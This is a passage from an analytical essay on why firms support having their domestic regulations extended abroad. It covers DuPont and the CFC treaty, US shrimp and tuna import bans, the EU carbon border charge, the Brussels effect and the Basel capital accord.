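Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports. Producers could use the extra production allowance to supply developing countries or to consolidate production with plants in other member countries. A country that used all of it would cut production by only 35 percent. Developing countries that used few CFCs could delay their cuts by ten years. Maxwell and Briscoe date the 50 percent cut to 2000, but under the treaty it begins in July 1998 unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, vote otherwise.

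The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. It put no limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which contain chlorine but do much less harm to ozone than CFCs, or on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. The large producers hoped to sell these two families of chemicals in place of CFCs.

### Parity with European producers

According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's support for the treaty depended on whether American officials could assure it that no provision would give European producers a competitive advantage. American negotiating instructions published by the National Security Archive also made it policy "to insure that U S industry is not disadvantaged in any way through participation".

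Days before the treaty was signed, the administration demanded that it take effect only if every producing country approved it, to protect American companies from competitors in countries that might not ratify. The OECD Convention later included a similar but milder clause. The Los Angeles Times (1987) complained in an editorial that the administration had turned good environmental policy into "bad trade policy".

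But the reduction schedule did little to undo the handicap from the spray ban. Each country's cuts were measured from its own 1986 level, and by then American producers had long since lost the spray market. European producers, who still had theirs, could make many of their early cuts in sprays, where Falkner says the technical barriers were low, while the Americans had to find cuts in refrigeration, foams and solvents. A company that mainly wanted to make up for the 1978 ban would have asked for an earlier base year or for credit for cuts already made. DuPont supported a treaty with neither, so parity looks more like a condition of its support than the reason for it.

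The timing supports the same conclusion. American producers had been at a disadvantage for eight years before they backed worldwide limits, and they spent most of that time trying to prevent further regulation at home.

### Avoiding a stricter American rule

In 1987 DuPont told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". Greenpeace's case study *Du Pont* quotes the testimony as an example of corporate delay. DuPont already supported a treaty and was objecting to the United States acting alone again, but its support for the treaty was therefore partly an argument against domestic rules. Its 1986 statement had asked that any further American regulation be "consistent with international agreements", and a mild treaty would give the EPA a standard it need not exceed. DuPont also wanted a transition lasting 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted one of ten.

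DuPont had sympathisers inside the government. In March 1987, in a list of questions for a White House meeting, the Commerce Department asked whether the EPA would roll back its rules if the treaty turned out weaker. It also argued that American action in the 1970s had failed to reduce CFC emissions, that Europeans were still using CFC sprays, and that acting alone again would be no more successful and might seriously harm US industry. The claim about the 1970s is doubtful even on DuPont's account, which credited spray restrictions in the United States and some other countries with keeping world production below its 1974 peak until 1983.

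Strict regulation was still a real threat, because DuPont could no longer count on the administration to stop the EPA. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes how President Reagan, urged by the State Department and the EPA, overruled Cabinet members who opposed the American objectives for the treaty. Secretary of State George Shultz blocked the Interior Department, the trade representative and the budget office when they tried to weaken it. DuPont was therefore not the only reason the United States pushed for a treaty.

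For a while, the treaty gave the industry the domestic rules it wanted. When the EPA proposed rules to carry out the treaty, Fay was "glad they stuck closely to the international accord", the Los Angeles Times reported in *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. EPA head Lee Thomas had earlier called for a 95 percent cut but now said a 50 percent cut would maintain current ozone levels.

Objections to unilateral action also came from outside the industry. In March 1987 Thomas warned Congress that American controls might reduce the pressure on other countries to reach an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*. Ten years earlier, several senators had predicted the opposite about the FCPA, expecting an American law to provide leverage for a treaty.

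DuPont also didn't act like a company that wanted a global rule only to delay a domestic one. It tried to persuade other producers to follow its lead, and the Europeans reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, though only one that allowed some growth. Negotiators finished the treaty within a year of DuPont's announcement. The treaty expressly allows any country to adopt stricter measures, so it could make a tough American law less likely but couldn't prevent one.

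The best evidence for this motive is that the Alliance changed its position too. Many of its members bought CFCs and would have to pay more for substitutes, so profit from selling substitutes can't explain their support. They had reason to fear a sudden domestic ban, which could leave them without CFCs for equipment they already owned. But DuPont had lobbied them, so some may simply have followed their supplier.

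### Profit from substitutes

By the mid-1980s the two most common CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, earned DuPont little, and it was giving large customers heavy discounts. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the industry expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as CFCs. Making them required difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few large companies could compete. Refrigerator makers could absorb the higher price because the refrigerant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. But they had no reason to pay it while CFCs were available, and only governments could restrict CFCs.

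DuPont hoped to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs. The day after the treaty was signed, a DuPont spokeswoman estimated the price of substitutes at two to five times that of CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. At those prices, the switch could have raised or lowered revenue. For example, a company that went from selling 100 units of CFCs at $1 each to selling 40 units of a substitute would need to charge $2.50 each to keep its revenue at $100. It would take in $80 at a price of $2 and $200 at a price of $5. Substitutes also cost more to make.

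Greenpeace quotes Joseph Glas, who ran DuPont's CFC business, as saying that with 70 percent of a $3 billion market about to be "regulated out of existence, there is a tremendous market potential". It also quotes Mostafa Tolba, the former head of the UN Environment Programme, as saying in 1990 that the industry had supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and the treaty gave companies an equal chance to sell more profitable products. DuPont officials denied that patents had influenced them. Patents are a poor explanation for a change in 1986, because CFCs had been on sale since the 1930s and the original patents must have expired decades earlier.

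European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough on CFC substitutes, but there is little sign of one. DuPont wanted mild limits and plenty of time, whereas a company with a substitute ready for sale should want strict limits soon. After the treaty was signed, DuPont's spokeswoman said that there was no need for its cuts and that alternatives were still five to seven years away. In Washington, Commerce officials doubted that HFC-134a, the main candidate to replace CFC-12, would ever become available, calling it a "mysterious substance" from "an unknown source".

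Gradual limits could also be profitable because capping the supply of a product that people still need raises its price, and the existing producers keep the increase. In the summer of 1988, EPA officials estimated that the treaty's quotas could bring CFC makers up to $7.2 billion in extra profit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. Steed replied that DuPont expected no windfall. Profit from higher CFC prices fits DuPont's preference for slow cuts better than profit from selling substitutes does, but Maxwell and Briscoe mention it only as a motive outsiders might have suspected.

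### The decision to stop making CFCs

On 4 March 1988 Heckert wrote to senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Eleven days later a scientific panel that included DuPont's McFarland reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. By then, aircraft measurements had also linked chlorine to the Antarctic ozone hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

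DuPont officials attributed the decision to stop making CFCs to the science. One told Congress that nobody had discussed its financial effects the week it was made. McFarland (2007), in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*, said that DuPont had acted "voluntarily and unilaterally", over two years before governments agreed to a phase-out. The speed of the decision and the company's 1975 promise to stop if the evidence became strong enough both support this account.

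Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont's decision to withdraw from CFCs was easier than it looked. The company had been moving towards substitutes since 1986 and knew that the new findings would bring faster regulation. One of its vice-presidents argued that other producers would announce their withdrawal if DuPont didn't, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the credit. It was also giving up little revenue, since Falkner reports that CFCs brought in only 2 percent of the total in 1987. Greenpeace points to a 1992 advertisement in which DuPont promised to stop selling CFCs as soon as possible, but only in the "US and other developed countries". CFCs do the same damage wherever they are released, so concern for the ozone layer can't have been the whole explanation.

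Once DuPont had committed itself, it wanted other countries to move faster. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas urged all nations to speed up ratification and start considering further steps. In 1991 DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to bring forward the American timetable. One would expect this from a company with substitutes to sell. A few years earlier, DuPont had instead asked for a 20-to-30-year transition.

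Fear of a domestic rule seems the best explanation for why US producers came to favour worldwide limits in September 1986. European producers had held their advantage for years, and DuPont had long known that substitutes would be expensive. The ozone hole and the prospect of strict American regulation were new. Substitutes made it affordable for US producers to support limits, and became a stronger motive as DuPont invested in them.

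Falkner calls the treaty "very much a second best solution" for the producers, and their failure to campaign for limits before 1986 supports this view. A company confident of profiting from substitutes would have campaigned for limits even without the threat of regulation at home. DuPont had candidate substitutes in 1980, yet it helped set up a lobby against regulation.

### What the producers gained and what they did not foresee

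The large producers got a market for substitutes. DuPont revived its research in 1986 and committed over $30 million to it in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any competitor. At a 1990 meeting in London, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 but set only a voluntary end date, 2040 at the latest, for the substitutes known as HCFCs. They also rejected compulsory licensing, which would have made companies share their technology with developing countries. Smaller producers, especially in those countries, couldn't afford the new chemistry and lost the most.

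Companies' investments also affected what their governments asked for next. In the early 1980s, the Americans had wanted strict limits and the Europeans had resisted. In the early 1990s, most European governments wanted an early end to HCFCs, while the United States and France defended them. ICI had moved more decisively into HFCs than DuPont and Atochem, which had invested in both. This reversal is stronger evidence than anything from 1986 that substitutes influenced lobbying, because the companies now wanted different clauses in the same treaty.

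The German producers Hoechst and Solvay came closer to the level-playing-field motive. In 1989 they set a target of ending CFC production by 1995, then urged their government to seek the same reductions throughout Europe so they would compete on equal terms. Their target was voluntary at first, although a parliamentary commission had already called for a 95 percent cut. Hoechst was also tired of bad publicity, and CFCs made up only about 0.5 percent of its sales.

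The producers' main miscalculation was about their customers. They had assumed that most CFC users would wait for a similar chemical that worked in existing equipment, but many found ways to do without one:

- European spray makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs and harmless to ozone. DuPont had expected to lose this market, but European producers had hoped to sell HCFC-22 there.
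- Electronics companies had used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and DuPont had planned to sell them a replacement. They turned instead to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, which cost DuPont the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.
- Refrigerator makers mostly stayed with the chemical industry, except in Germany and a few other European countries. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. By 1996 such systems had 90 percent of the German household market, a serious blow to Hoechst's plans for HFCs.

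DuPont's technological power was strongest where customers depended on it for solutions. Electronics companies, by contrast, were used to changing their own processes quickly and had no close ties to chemical suppliers. One manager told Maxwell and Briscoe that his industry thought it "would be better off moving at our own pace".

Congress also imposed a windfall profits tax on CFCs, which captured part of the revenue producers would have earned from scarcity. But the tax narrowed the price gap between CFCs and their substitutes, so it can't have been a pure loss for a company selling both. Maxwell and Briscoe count the faster American phase-out, by the end of 1995, as another setback for DuPont. That is odd, because they also report that DuPont had encouraged it.

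Limits on the substitutes were a clearer setback. Environmental groups wanted to ban many HCFCs because these chemicals still damaged ozone. DuPont objected that users had no adequate alternative and that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in substitutes. Congress nevertheless passed a law in 1990 that would eventually ban HCFC-22, the most widely used HCFC. DuPont accepted limits on the most harmful HCFCs by 1991 but kept defending the less harmful ones.

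Maxwell and Briscoe think the major producers gained substantially, but Falkner denies that the industry ever found a "win-win" solution, since it lost a profitable niche market and had to pay for the conversion. Neither source gives figures for DuPont's profit on substitutes.

### HFCs and support without a domestic phase-down

HFCs solved the ozone problem but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. American producers asked for limits on them much earlier than they had for CFCs. In 2007 McFarland, testifying for DuPont, suggested that Congress cap the sale of HFCs that cause the most warming, with possible "special consideration" for milder alternatives. DuPont was developing such alternatives. The leading candidates to replace HFC-134a in car air conditioning had about 3 percent of its warming effect, and the European Union was due to start phasing HFC-134a out of new car models in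 2011.

Governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol in 2016, through the Kigali Amendment. The main American trade associations for chemicals and air conditioning supported the amendment, even though Congress did not pass a law to phase down HFCs until December 2020. American companies' investment in replacements explains this support better than the level-playing-field motive does, because they did not yet face a national phase-down that could lose them business to foreign rivals. As in 1986, some may also have wanted to influence a domestic rule they expected anyway.

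DuPont's position on HCFCs in 2007 was more mixed. The United States was already phasing them out, while developing countries faced no limits until 2015 and could keep using them until 2040. McFarland asked for a faster schedule in those countries. He also opposed a Chinese request for carbon credits for newer HCFC-22 plants, which could have earned more by destroying a by-product than by selling the chemical. A firm bound by domestic rules would take much the same positions on competitors that were not. But he also wanted a faster phase-out in the United States and other developed countries, which would have added to the burden on American producers. That request makes more sense for a company that already sold the replacements.

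The industry was open about its competitive interest by the time the EPA issued its HFC rule in September 2021. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) and other trade groups, including the Alliance, which had by then replaced "CFC" in its name with "Atmospheric", praised the rule in a joint statement, saying it would let American manufacturers "maintain a technological advantage over foreign competitors".

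## How governments press other countries to adopt the rule

Foreign governments have little reason to bind their own firms for the sake of another country's exporters. While only one country has the rule, firms elsewhere gain the business that its firms lose. In the earlier model, the bound firm lost 18 to unbound rivals. If a single foreign rival gained all 18, its earnings would rise from 50 to 68. They would fall to 48 if its own government adopted the rule, so extension would cost that rival 20. This loss can deter even governments acting in good faith. *Stuck In the Mud?* (1997), a paper for an OECD study, argues that competition for world markets mostly keeps governments from raising environmental standards alone, rather than driving those standards down.

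A threat to the rival's exports can persuade its government to adopt the rule. Suppose the rival earns *m* in the market of the country with the rule and couldn't replace that money elsewhere, and its government thinks the market will close with probability *c* if it refuses. Refusing then earns the rival 68 − *mc* on average, so adopting the rule earns it more only when *mc* is more than 20. If *m* is 40, the government must think a ban is more than 50 percent likely. If *m* is 25, it must think a ban is more than 80 percent likely, and if *m* is below 20, even a certain ban won't work.

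Governments can also pay other countries to adopt the rule. With an offer worth *t*, adoption is worthwhile when *mc* + *t* is more than 20. Governments can pursue foreign firms directly, as American prosecutors did over bribery, or withhold something other countries need, such as AI chips.

### DeSombre's theory

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre studied 13 American import laws and found environmentalists and industry working together, a finding she later developed into a general theory. In *Domestic sources of international environmental policy*, DeSombre (2000) asks which of its environmental rules the United States tries to spread, and when other countries go along. She examines rules on endangered species, air pollution and fisheries, including some that the government never tried to spread, which allowed her to identify what was different about the rest.

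She argues that the United States pushes a rule abroad when both environmentalists and a regulated industry would gain from its spread. Either group is weaker alone. Environmentalists have to overcome importers, consumers and diplomats, who all dislike trade restrictions, while an industry looks as if it simply wants protection.

In her account, whether other countries adopt the rule depends on American power. The threat to close the American market has to be credible, and the market has to be one the target can't easily do without. Closing a market also hurts the country that closes it, so foreign governments have reason to expect a bluff. They should take the threat more seriously when an American industry would profit from the ban and an environmental group is ready to sue to have it imposed.

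Many threats never lead to a ban. DeSombre points out in *Environmental Harm as Economic Subsidy* that the most successful sanctions never have to be imposed, so a count of import bans misses many of the successes. This is right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a country that changes its fishing rules after an American threat may have had other reasons, and there are no trade figures from a ban to examine.

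The failure of a smaller country, Austria, fits the theory. In the early 1990s it required labels on tropical timber and raised its tariff on the wood. Exporting countries complained and threatened to boycott Austrian companies, and Austria repealed the law. Austria bought too little timber to make compliance worthwhile for the exporting countries, and it had more to lose than they did. The law was also badly designed, because the tariff applied to all tropical timber, no matter how carefully loggers had harvested it.

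Political scientists received DeSombre's book well. A review in the *American Political Science Review*, *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy* (2001), calls her analysis "trenchant". The sharper criticism is of the import bans she describes, which put much of the burden on workers in poorer countries, whom nobody consults. Critics argue that money and technical help would be fairer and more efficient. DeSombre herself takes the worry about bullying seriously. Her evidence comes from one country with an unusually large market, so it can't show how far a country with a mid-sized market would get with the same coalition at home.

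### Shrimp and sea turtles

Shrimp trawlers' nets also catch sea turtles, which drown because they can't surface to breathe. NOAA's *Turtle Excluder Device Regulatory History* (2014), a chronology from the US agency that manages ocean fisheries, gives a 1987 estimate that offshore trawlers in the southeastern United States killed nearly 11,000 turtles a year. By 1981 the government had developed a turtle excluder device, a metal frame with a trap door inside the net. In tests it released 97 percent of the turtles and lost no shrimp. The government then gave the devices to shrimpers who agreed to use them, but by late 1986 less than 3 percent of the fleet had done so.

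In June 1987 the government made the devices compulsory, in phases, for most larger trawlers in offshore waters. Shrimpers sued, and several state legislatures and Congress intervened. For almost three years the rule applied only in some places and seasons. In July 1989 about 200 shrimp boats crowded the channel at Galveston, Texas, and another 300 jammed the approach to Corpus Christi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The shrimpers called the device cumbersome and costly, and argued that a trap door big enough for a turtle also lets out shrimp.

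Four months after the blockade, Congress passed a law known as Section 609. It required the State Department to negotiate turtle agreements with other countries, and from May 1991 it barred shrimp from any country whose protection of turtles was not comparable to the American programme. American shrimpers had not won repeal, but their foreign competitors would have to use the device or lose access to the American market.

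The State Department applied the ban narrowly, to the Caribbean and western Atlantic. Environmental groups sued to widen it, and the Georgia Fishermen's Association joined the Sierra Club and the Humane Society as a plaintiff in *Earth Island Institute v. Christopher* (1996). This alliance is an especially clear example of DeSombre's coalition. The court ruled in December 1995 that the law covered every country that catches shrimp, which by DeSombre's count raised the number affected to 70. In April 1996 it ordered the government to block shrimp from all countries without adequate turtle policies, a decision that Kibel, in *Justice For the Sea Turtle*, calls a landmark. The plaintiffs thus made the threat more credible than American diplomats wanted.

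The State Department's 1996 guidelines softened the ruling. According to *Turtle Island Restoration Network v. Evans*, a later case brought by environmental groups, the guidelines let in individual shipments from boats that used the device, even if the rest of that country's fleet did not. This made compliance much cheaper for exporters, but a country could now satisfy American customs without requiring the device on most of its trawlers. That protects fewer turtles and does not help American shrimpers who compete with those trawlers in third countries.

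India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in October 1996, and in 1998 the WTO ruled against the United States twice. The appeal judges objected mainly to how the government had applied the law. It had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt and negotiated a treaty with countries in its own hemisphere, while Asian countries got about four months and no comparable talks. The United States revised its guidelines and began negotiating in Asia. In October 2001 the appeal judges rejected Malaysia's attempt to overturn the ban, as Pruzin (2001) reported.

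DeSombre and Barkin (2002), in *Turtles and Trade*, note that environmentalists made the turtle a symbol of the WTO's hostility to nature after 1998 but hardly noticed the 2001 ruling. In their reading, the WTO lets a country restrict imports unilaterally for environmental reasons if it treats all exporters fairly, can show signs of success and also tries to reach an agreement. A government that wants to use its market to spread a rule can probably meet those conditions, though they rule out the quickest and crudest forms of pressure.

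### What foreign shrimp fleets did

The Federal Register (2026), where the State Department publishes its yearly decisions, shows why each country may sell wild-caught shrimp to the United States.

| Reason for approval, April 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Turtle protection comparable to the American programme | 12 |
| Shrimp grounds only in cold water, where turtles are rare | 16 |
| Only small boats with hand-hauled nets, or other harmless methods | 8, and Hong Kong |
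| Approval for particular fisheries only | 6 |

Only 12 of the 36 fully approved countries qualified by having a rule like the American one. The State Department's *Certifications Pursuant to Section 609 of Public Law 101–162* (2006) listed 14, so by this measure the rule has not spread in twenty years. Ten of the 12 are in Latin America or on its Caribbean coast, including Mexico and Ecuador, which sell a lot of wild shrimp to Americans. The other two are Nigeria and Gabon. None of the four Asian countries that went to the WTO is among the 12.

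The market, which DeSombre emphasizes, explains much of this. The ban doesn't cover farmed shrimp, which is most of what Asian exporters sell to the United States, so their *m* in the model is small. The Latin American countries also had more years of American pressure and help, so the size of their trade may not be the only reason they complied.

The ban also failed to keep out all the shrimp it covered. The Southern Shrimp Alliance's *State Department Makes No Changes to Section 609 Certifications in 2026* (2026) uses official trade figures to show that the United States imported about 6.7 million pounds of wild-caught shrimp from India in 2022, although India has never had approval. By 2025 that had fallen to 107,000 pounds. India's government has meanwhile run 152 awareness programmes on turtle excluder devices and offered to share the cost of buying them. The Alliance represents American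 shrimpers and wants credit for better enforcement, but the order of events supports its account, because India had ignored the law for decades while its shrimp still got in.

Much as one would expect of bound firms, the shrimpers have lobbied for $600,000 to enforce the ban, and the Alliance's director says it helps them "compete on a level playing field". National Fisherman's *Shrimpers demands action on turtle conservation standards* reports that two shrimpers' groups asked the State Department to suspend Peru and Guatemala. The department suspended Peru from June 2025 because Peru's programme was no longer comparable, but left Guatemala approved. Even so, Peru remained the fifth-largest supplier of wild shrimp that year and sold more in the first two months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

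### Tuna and the limits of a threat

An earlier American campaign, over tuna, went further and shows how a threat can stop working. In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna swim beneath dolphins, so fishermen used to catch them by surrounding the dolphins with nets, which drowned many dolphins. Fagundes Cezar (2017) describes in *The Politics of ‘Dolphin-Safe’ Tuna in the United States* how the American tuna industry opposed the 1972 law that restricted this practice. The law bound only American boats, and the industry later supported amendments in 1984 and 1988 that barred tuna from countries without comparable protection. An industry group told Congress that the 1988 import rules "were long overdue".

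Officials were slow to impose embargoes. Senator John Breaux said they feared that abrupt action would drive foreign fleets to sell elsewhere, and the United States would lose its influence over them. Courts eventually ordered the embargoes. Mexico complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, and a panel ruled in its favour in 1991.

By then consumers had become a bigger obstacle for Mexico than import restrictions. In April 1990 the three largest sellers of canned tuna in the United States announced that they would stop buying tuna caught by encircling dolphins, and Congress soon restricted the "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught in other ways. A Mexican boat that surrounded dolphins and released every one alive still couldn't use the label. The State and Commerce departments told Congress that foreign governments now believed the American market would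 stay closed to them whatever they did, so the prospect of access gave them little reason to save more dolphins.

The departments wanted an agreement instead. In 1992 the countries fishing in the region agreed to cut dolphin deaths by 80 percent between 1993 and 1999, and deaths fell enough that the administration cited the decline as a reason to lift the embargoes. The embargoes probably helped persuade the foreign fleets to negotiate, but unlike the embargoes and the label, the agreement let the fleets keep their fishing method.

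The American tuna industry split over the issue. Canning companies had moved much of their work to Asia, where they could buy tuna that didn't swim with dolphins, so the strict label cost them little. Owners of small boats couldn't sail that far and wanted to fish in the eastern Pacific again, so they supported lifting the embargoes and loosening the label, as a 1997 law tried to do. They had backed tough import rules only a few years earlier, but now they preferred a looser rule for everyone to a strict one that shut them out.

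### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The United States had tried to press other countries on its own. Under the Montreal Protocol, a group of countries did so together by agreeing to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, explains that joining was the obvious choice for a country that used CFCs but made none, because membership secured its supply.

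Such a rule gives outsiders more reason to join as membership grows. Suppose a country's trade in CFCs is worth 20 when it can deal with everyone, that joining costs it 5, and that members make up a share *s* of the world market. As a member it gets 20*s* − 5. As an outsider it can trade only with other outsiders and gets 20(1 − *s*).

| Members' share of the market | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
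|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 15 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 75% | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 13 | 2 |

The country should join once members have more than 62.5 percent of the market. Below that share, the same trade rule gives it a reason to stay out. The treaty's drafters avoided starting with too small a share by requiring ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption before the treaty could take effect.

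A country that makes its own CFCs has less reason to join. If foreign trade in CFCs is worth only 4 to it, it ends up with −1 if it joins and 0 if it stays out, even when every other country has joined. China and India were in roughly this position. One estimate at the time projected that they would use a third of the world's CFCs by 2008, and DeSombre warns that they might have supplied other outsiders and formed a rival trading bloc. Mexico was the only CFC producer in the developing world to sign at first.

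In 1990 members therefore agreed to add the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of giving up the chemicals. China joined the treaty soon afterwards, and India followed in 1992. By early 1999 richer countries had paid in more than $847 million. Much of it went to companies in those countries for equipment, chemicals and expertise, which gave their industries another reason to support the treaty.

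Countries paid to stop production can break their promises or demand more money. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one plant making halons, fire-fighting chemicals that also destroy ozone, while it was building others. The fund's committee refused to keep paying for closures in such cases. In 2000, DeSombre was unsure whether the large producers would keep their promises or demand more money. They did phase out CFCs, so her worry about rising demands now seems more relevant to other treaties than to this one.

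### The EU's charge on imported carbon

DeSombre suggested replacing import bans with a duty equal to what the rule costs domestic firms. A foreign shrimper could then fit the device or pay the duty, and a government could charge only for harm that its own firms already had to pay to avoid. The European Union now does something close to this for carbon dioxide, without needing a treaty.

The EU's carbon border charge covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy a certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in making the goods, at a price that follows the price of EU emission permits. The EU reduces the charge to account for the free permits that European producers still receive and for any carbon price already paid abroad.

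Suppose making a tonne of imported steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the EU's benchmark for that steel is 1.5 tonnes, and permits cost €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2026 European producers get free permits for 97.5 percent of the benchmark, so the importer pays only for emissions above that level, which are about 0.54 tonnes, or €43. The free permits end in 2034, and the importer would then pay for both tonnes, or €160. If the exporting country had charged €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the 2034 bill would be €100.

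Reporting began in October 2023, and importers have owed the charge since January 2026. As of December 2026, they have not yet had to buy certificates, which go on sale in February 2027. They must settle their 2026 account by the end of September 2027. A 2025 revision exempted anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year, which removed about 90 percent of importers but only about 1 percent of the emissions. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding about 180 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium, because manufacturers can otherwise avoid the charge by importing finished machine parts instead of the metal.

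France had argued for a carbon border charge since the 2000s. The steelmaker ArcelorMittal called for one in 2017. The European steel association backed the idea but wanted to keep free permits as well, the double protection that Carbon Market Watch complains about. Aluminium producers were more doubtful because much of their carbon cost comes through the price of electricity, which the charge on imported aluminium doesn't cover. Exporters in all these industries also complain that they will lose their free permits and get no help from the charge when they sell abroad, as when a European steelmaker sells in Brazil.

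The charge gives other governments a reason to price carbon, since they can collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey, which sells a large part of its steel and cement to Europe, has responded most clearly. It passed a climate law in July 2025 that sets up emissions trading, and its government had cited the European charge as a reason. China extended its emissions trading system to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, all of which the EU charges, but it had planned to cover heavy industry years before the charge existed. India is building a carbon market while denouncing the charge as unfair. Britain already had a carbon price, and plans its own border charge for January 2027. Russia has challenged the EU's charge at the WTO.

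The incentive to adopt a carbon price is limited. In the 2034 example, a country that makes 100 tonnes of steel and sends 10 to Europe would owe €1,600. To avoid that bill entirely, its government would have to charge its steelmakers €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which comes to €16,000 for all 100 tonnes of steel. The government would keep the money and could return some of it, but steelmakers that sell only at home would still object. Exporters can also send Europe the steel from their cleanest plants and sell the rest elsewhere, much as a shrimp exporter could put the turtle device on only some of its boats.

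### When firms adopt a foreign rule unasked

A rule can also spread abroad without government pressure. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels effect* in 2012 for cases in which companies follow an EU rule worldwide because making one version of their product is cheaper than making several. Apple, for example, opposed an EU law requiring a common charging port on phones, but it switched the iPhone to that port worldwide in 2023, more than a year before the deadline.

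A company will follow a rule everywhere if that costs less than making two versions of its product. Suppose a rule adds €2 to the cost of a phone and the company sells 100 million phones outside the EU. Following the rule everywhere costs an extra €200 million, so the company will do it if designing and shipping two versions would cost €300 million. If the rule adds €5 per phone, the extra cost rises to €500 million and the company will make two versions. Bradford's conditions for the effect fit this comparison: a large market, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, customers who can't move away, and products or operations that are hard to split up.

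Many operations are easy to split up by country. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Facebook offered similar privacy settings around the world, but it changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish company. Those users did not get the same legal rights as users in the EU.

The Brussels effect also leaves some rivals unbound. A Brazilian company that exports to Europe may follow the European rule in all its business, while a competitor that sells only in Brazil does not. The exporter then has a motive to level the playing field at home, and Bradford expects such companies to lobby their governments to copy the rule.

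In 2018 Brazil passed a data protection law modelled largely on the European one, and several other countries have similar laws. Lobbying by exporters may be one reason, but another may be that the EU lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protection it judges adequate. This condition for access to the EU market works rather like the American approval for shrimp.

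## Bank capital, oil payments and chip-making tools as further tests

American companies ended up backing treaties on both bribery and CFCs, so those cases are little help in explaining when firms choose a different course. Results in three other industries were more mixed. Banks got an international standard, oil companies got rid of their rule, and the foreign rivals of American chip-making toolmakers are still only partly bound by similar rules.

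### Banks and the Basel Accord

A bank's capital is the money its owners have in it. When borrowers default, the owners lose this money first, so a bank with more capital can take larger losses before its depositors are at risk. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it couldn't pay its foreign debts, and other Latin American countries soon followed. Several of the largest American banks had lent the region more than their entire capital.

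The Reagan administration asked Congress for $8.4 billion for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtor countries. Many legislators saw this as a bailout of the banks and wanted stricter supervision in return. The International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 told regulators to set minimum capital levels, and by 1985 they required banks to hold capital equal to 6 percent of total assets.

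The Act also told American officials to encourage other countries to strengthen their banks' capital. According to Saylor Academy's *Bank Regulatory Capital Requirements*, Congress acted partly out of concern that differences between national requirements would hurt American banks. Congress asked for the domestic rule and its extension abroad in the same law, whereas it had banned bribery 11 years before it ordered negotiations at the OECD.

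The rivals that worried American bankers most were Japanese. Japan's banks operated with much less capital, and Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, writes that cheaper funding had let them capture more than a third of international lending. To see why capital matters for price, suppose a bank's shareholders expect 15 percent a year and its depositors 8 percent. If the bank has to fund a $100 million loan with $6 million of capital, the money costs it $8.42 million a year. With only $3 million of capital, the cost is $8.21 million, so the second bank can charge $210,000 less. (This overstates the gap somewhat, because shareholders in a safer bank might accept a lower return.)

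American banks had little hope of getting capital rules repealed, because few politicians would have wanted to relax them after the government had to rescue Continental Illinois, one of the country's ten largest banks, in 1984. When the Federal Reserve proposed in 1986 to measure capital against the riskiness of a bank's assets, banks objected that their foreign competitors would face no similar rule.

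The Federal Reserve and the other American regulators then negotiated a common standard with the Bank of England, and the two sides announced it in January 1987. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) describes the agreement as a response to "growing demands from banks with international activities". It doesn't name the banks, and some may have wanted one set of rules instead of several. But competition was part of the complaint. Someone interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain, US chart regulations to ease risks in global banking* (1987) warned that without a world standard "the US banks lose out" to the Japanese. He added that American finance companies, such as General Motors' lending arm, didn't have to meet the capital standards either. A deal with Japan would not address competition from those companies.

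London and New York were the most important centres of international banking, and their regulators could make it hard for a poorly capitalised foreign bank to expand there. Japan agreed to terms later in 1987. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from twelve industrial countries, adopted the Basel Accord, which required international banks to have capital worth 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A loan to a company counted in full and a home mortgage at half, so a $100 loan to a company required $8 of capital and a $100 mortgage required $4.

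### A safer system or a transfer from Japan

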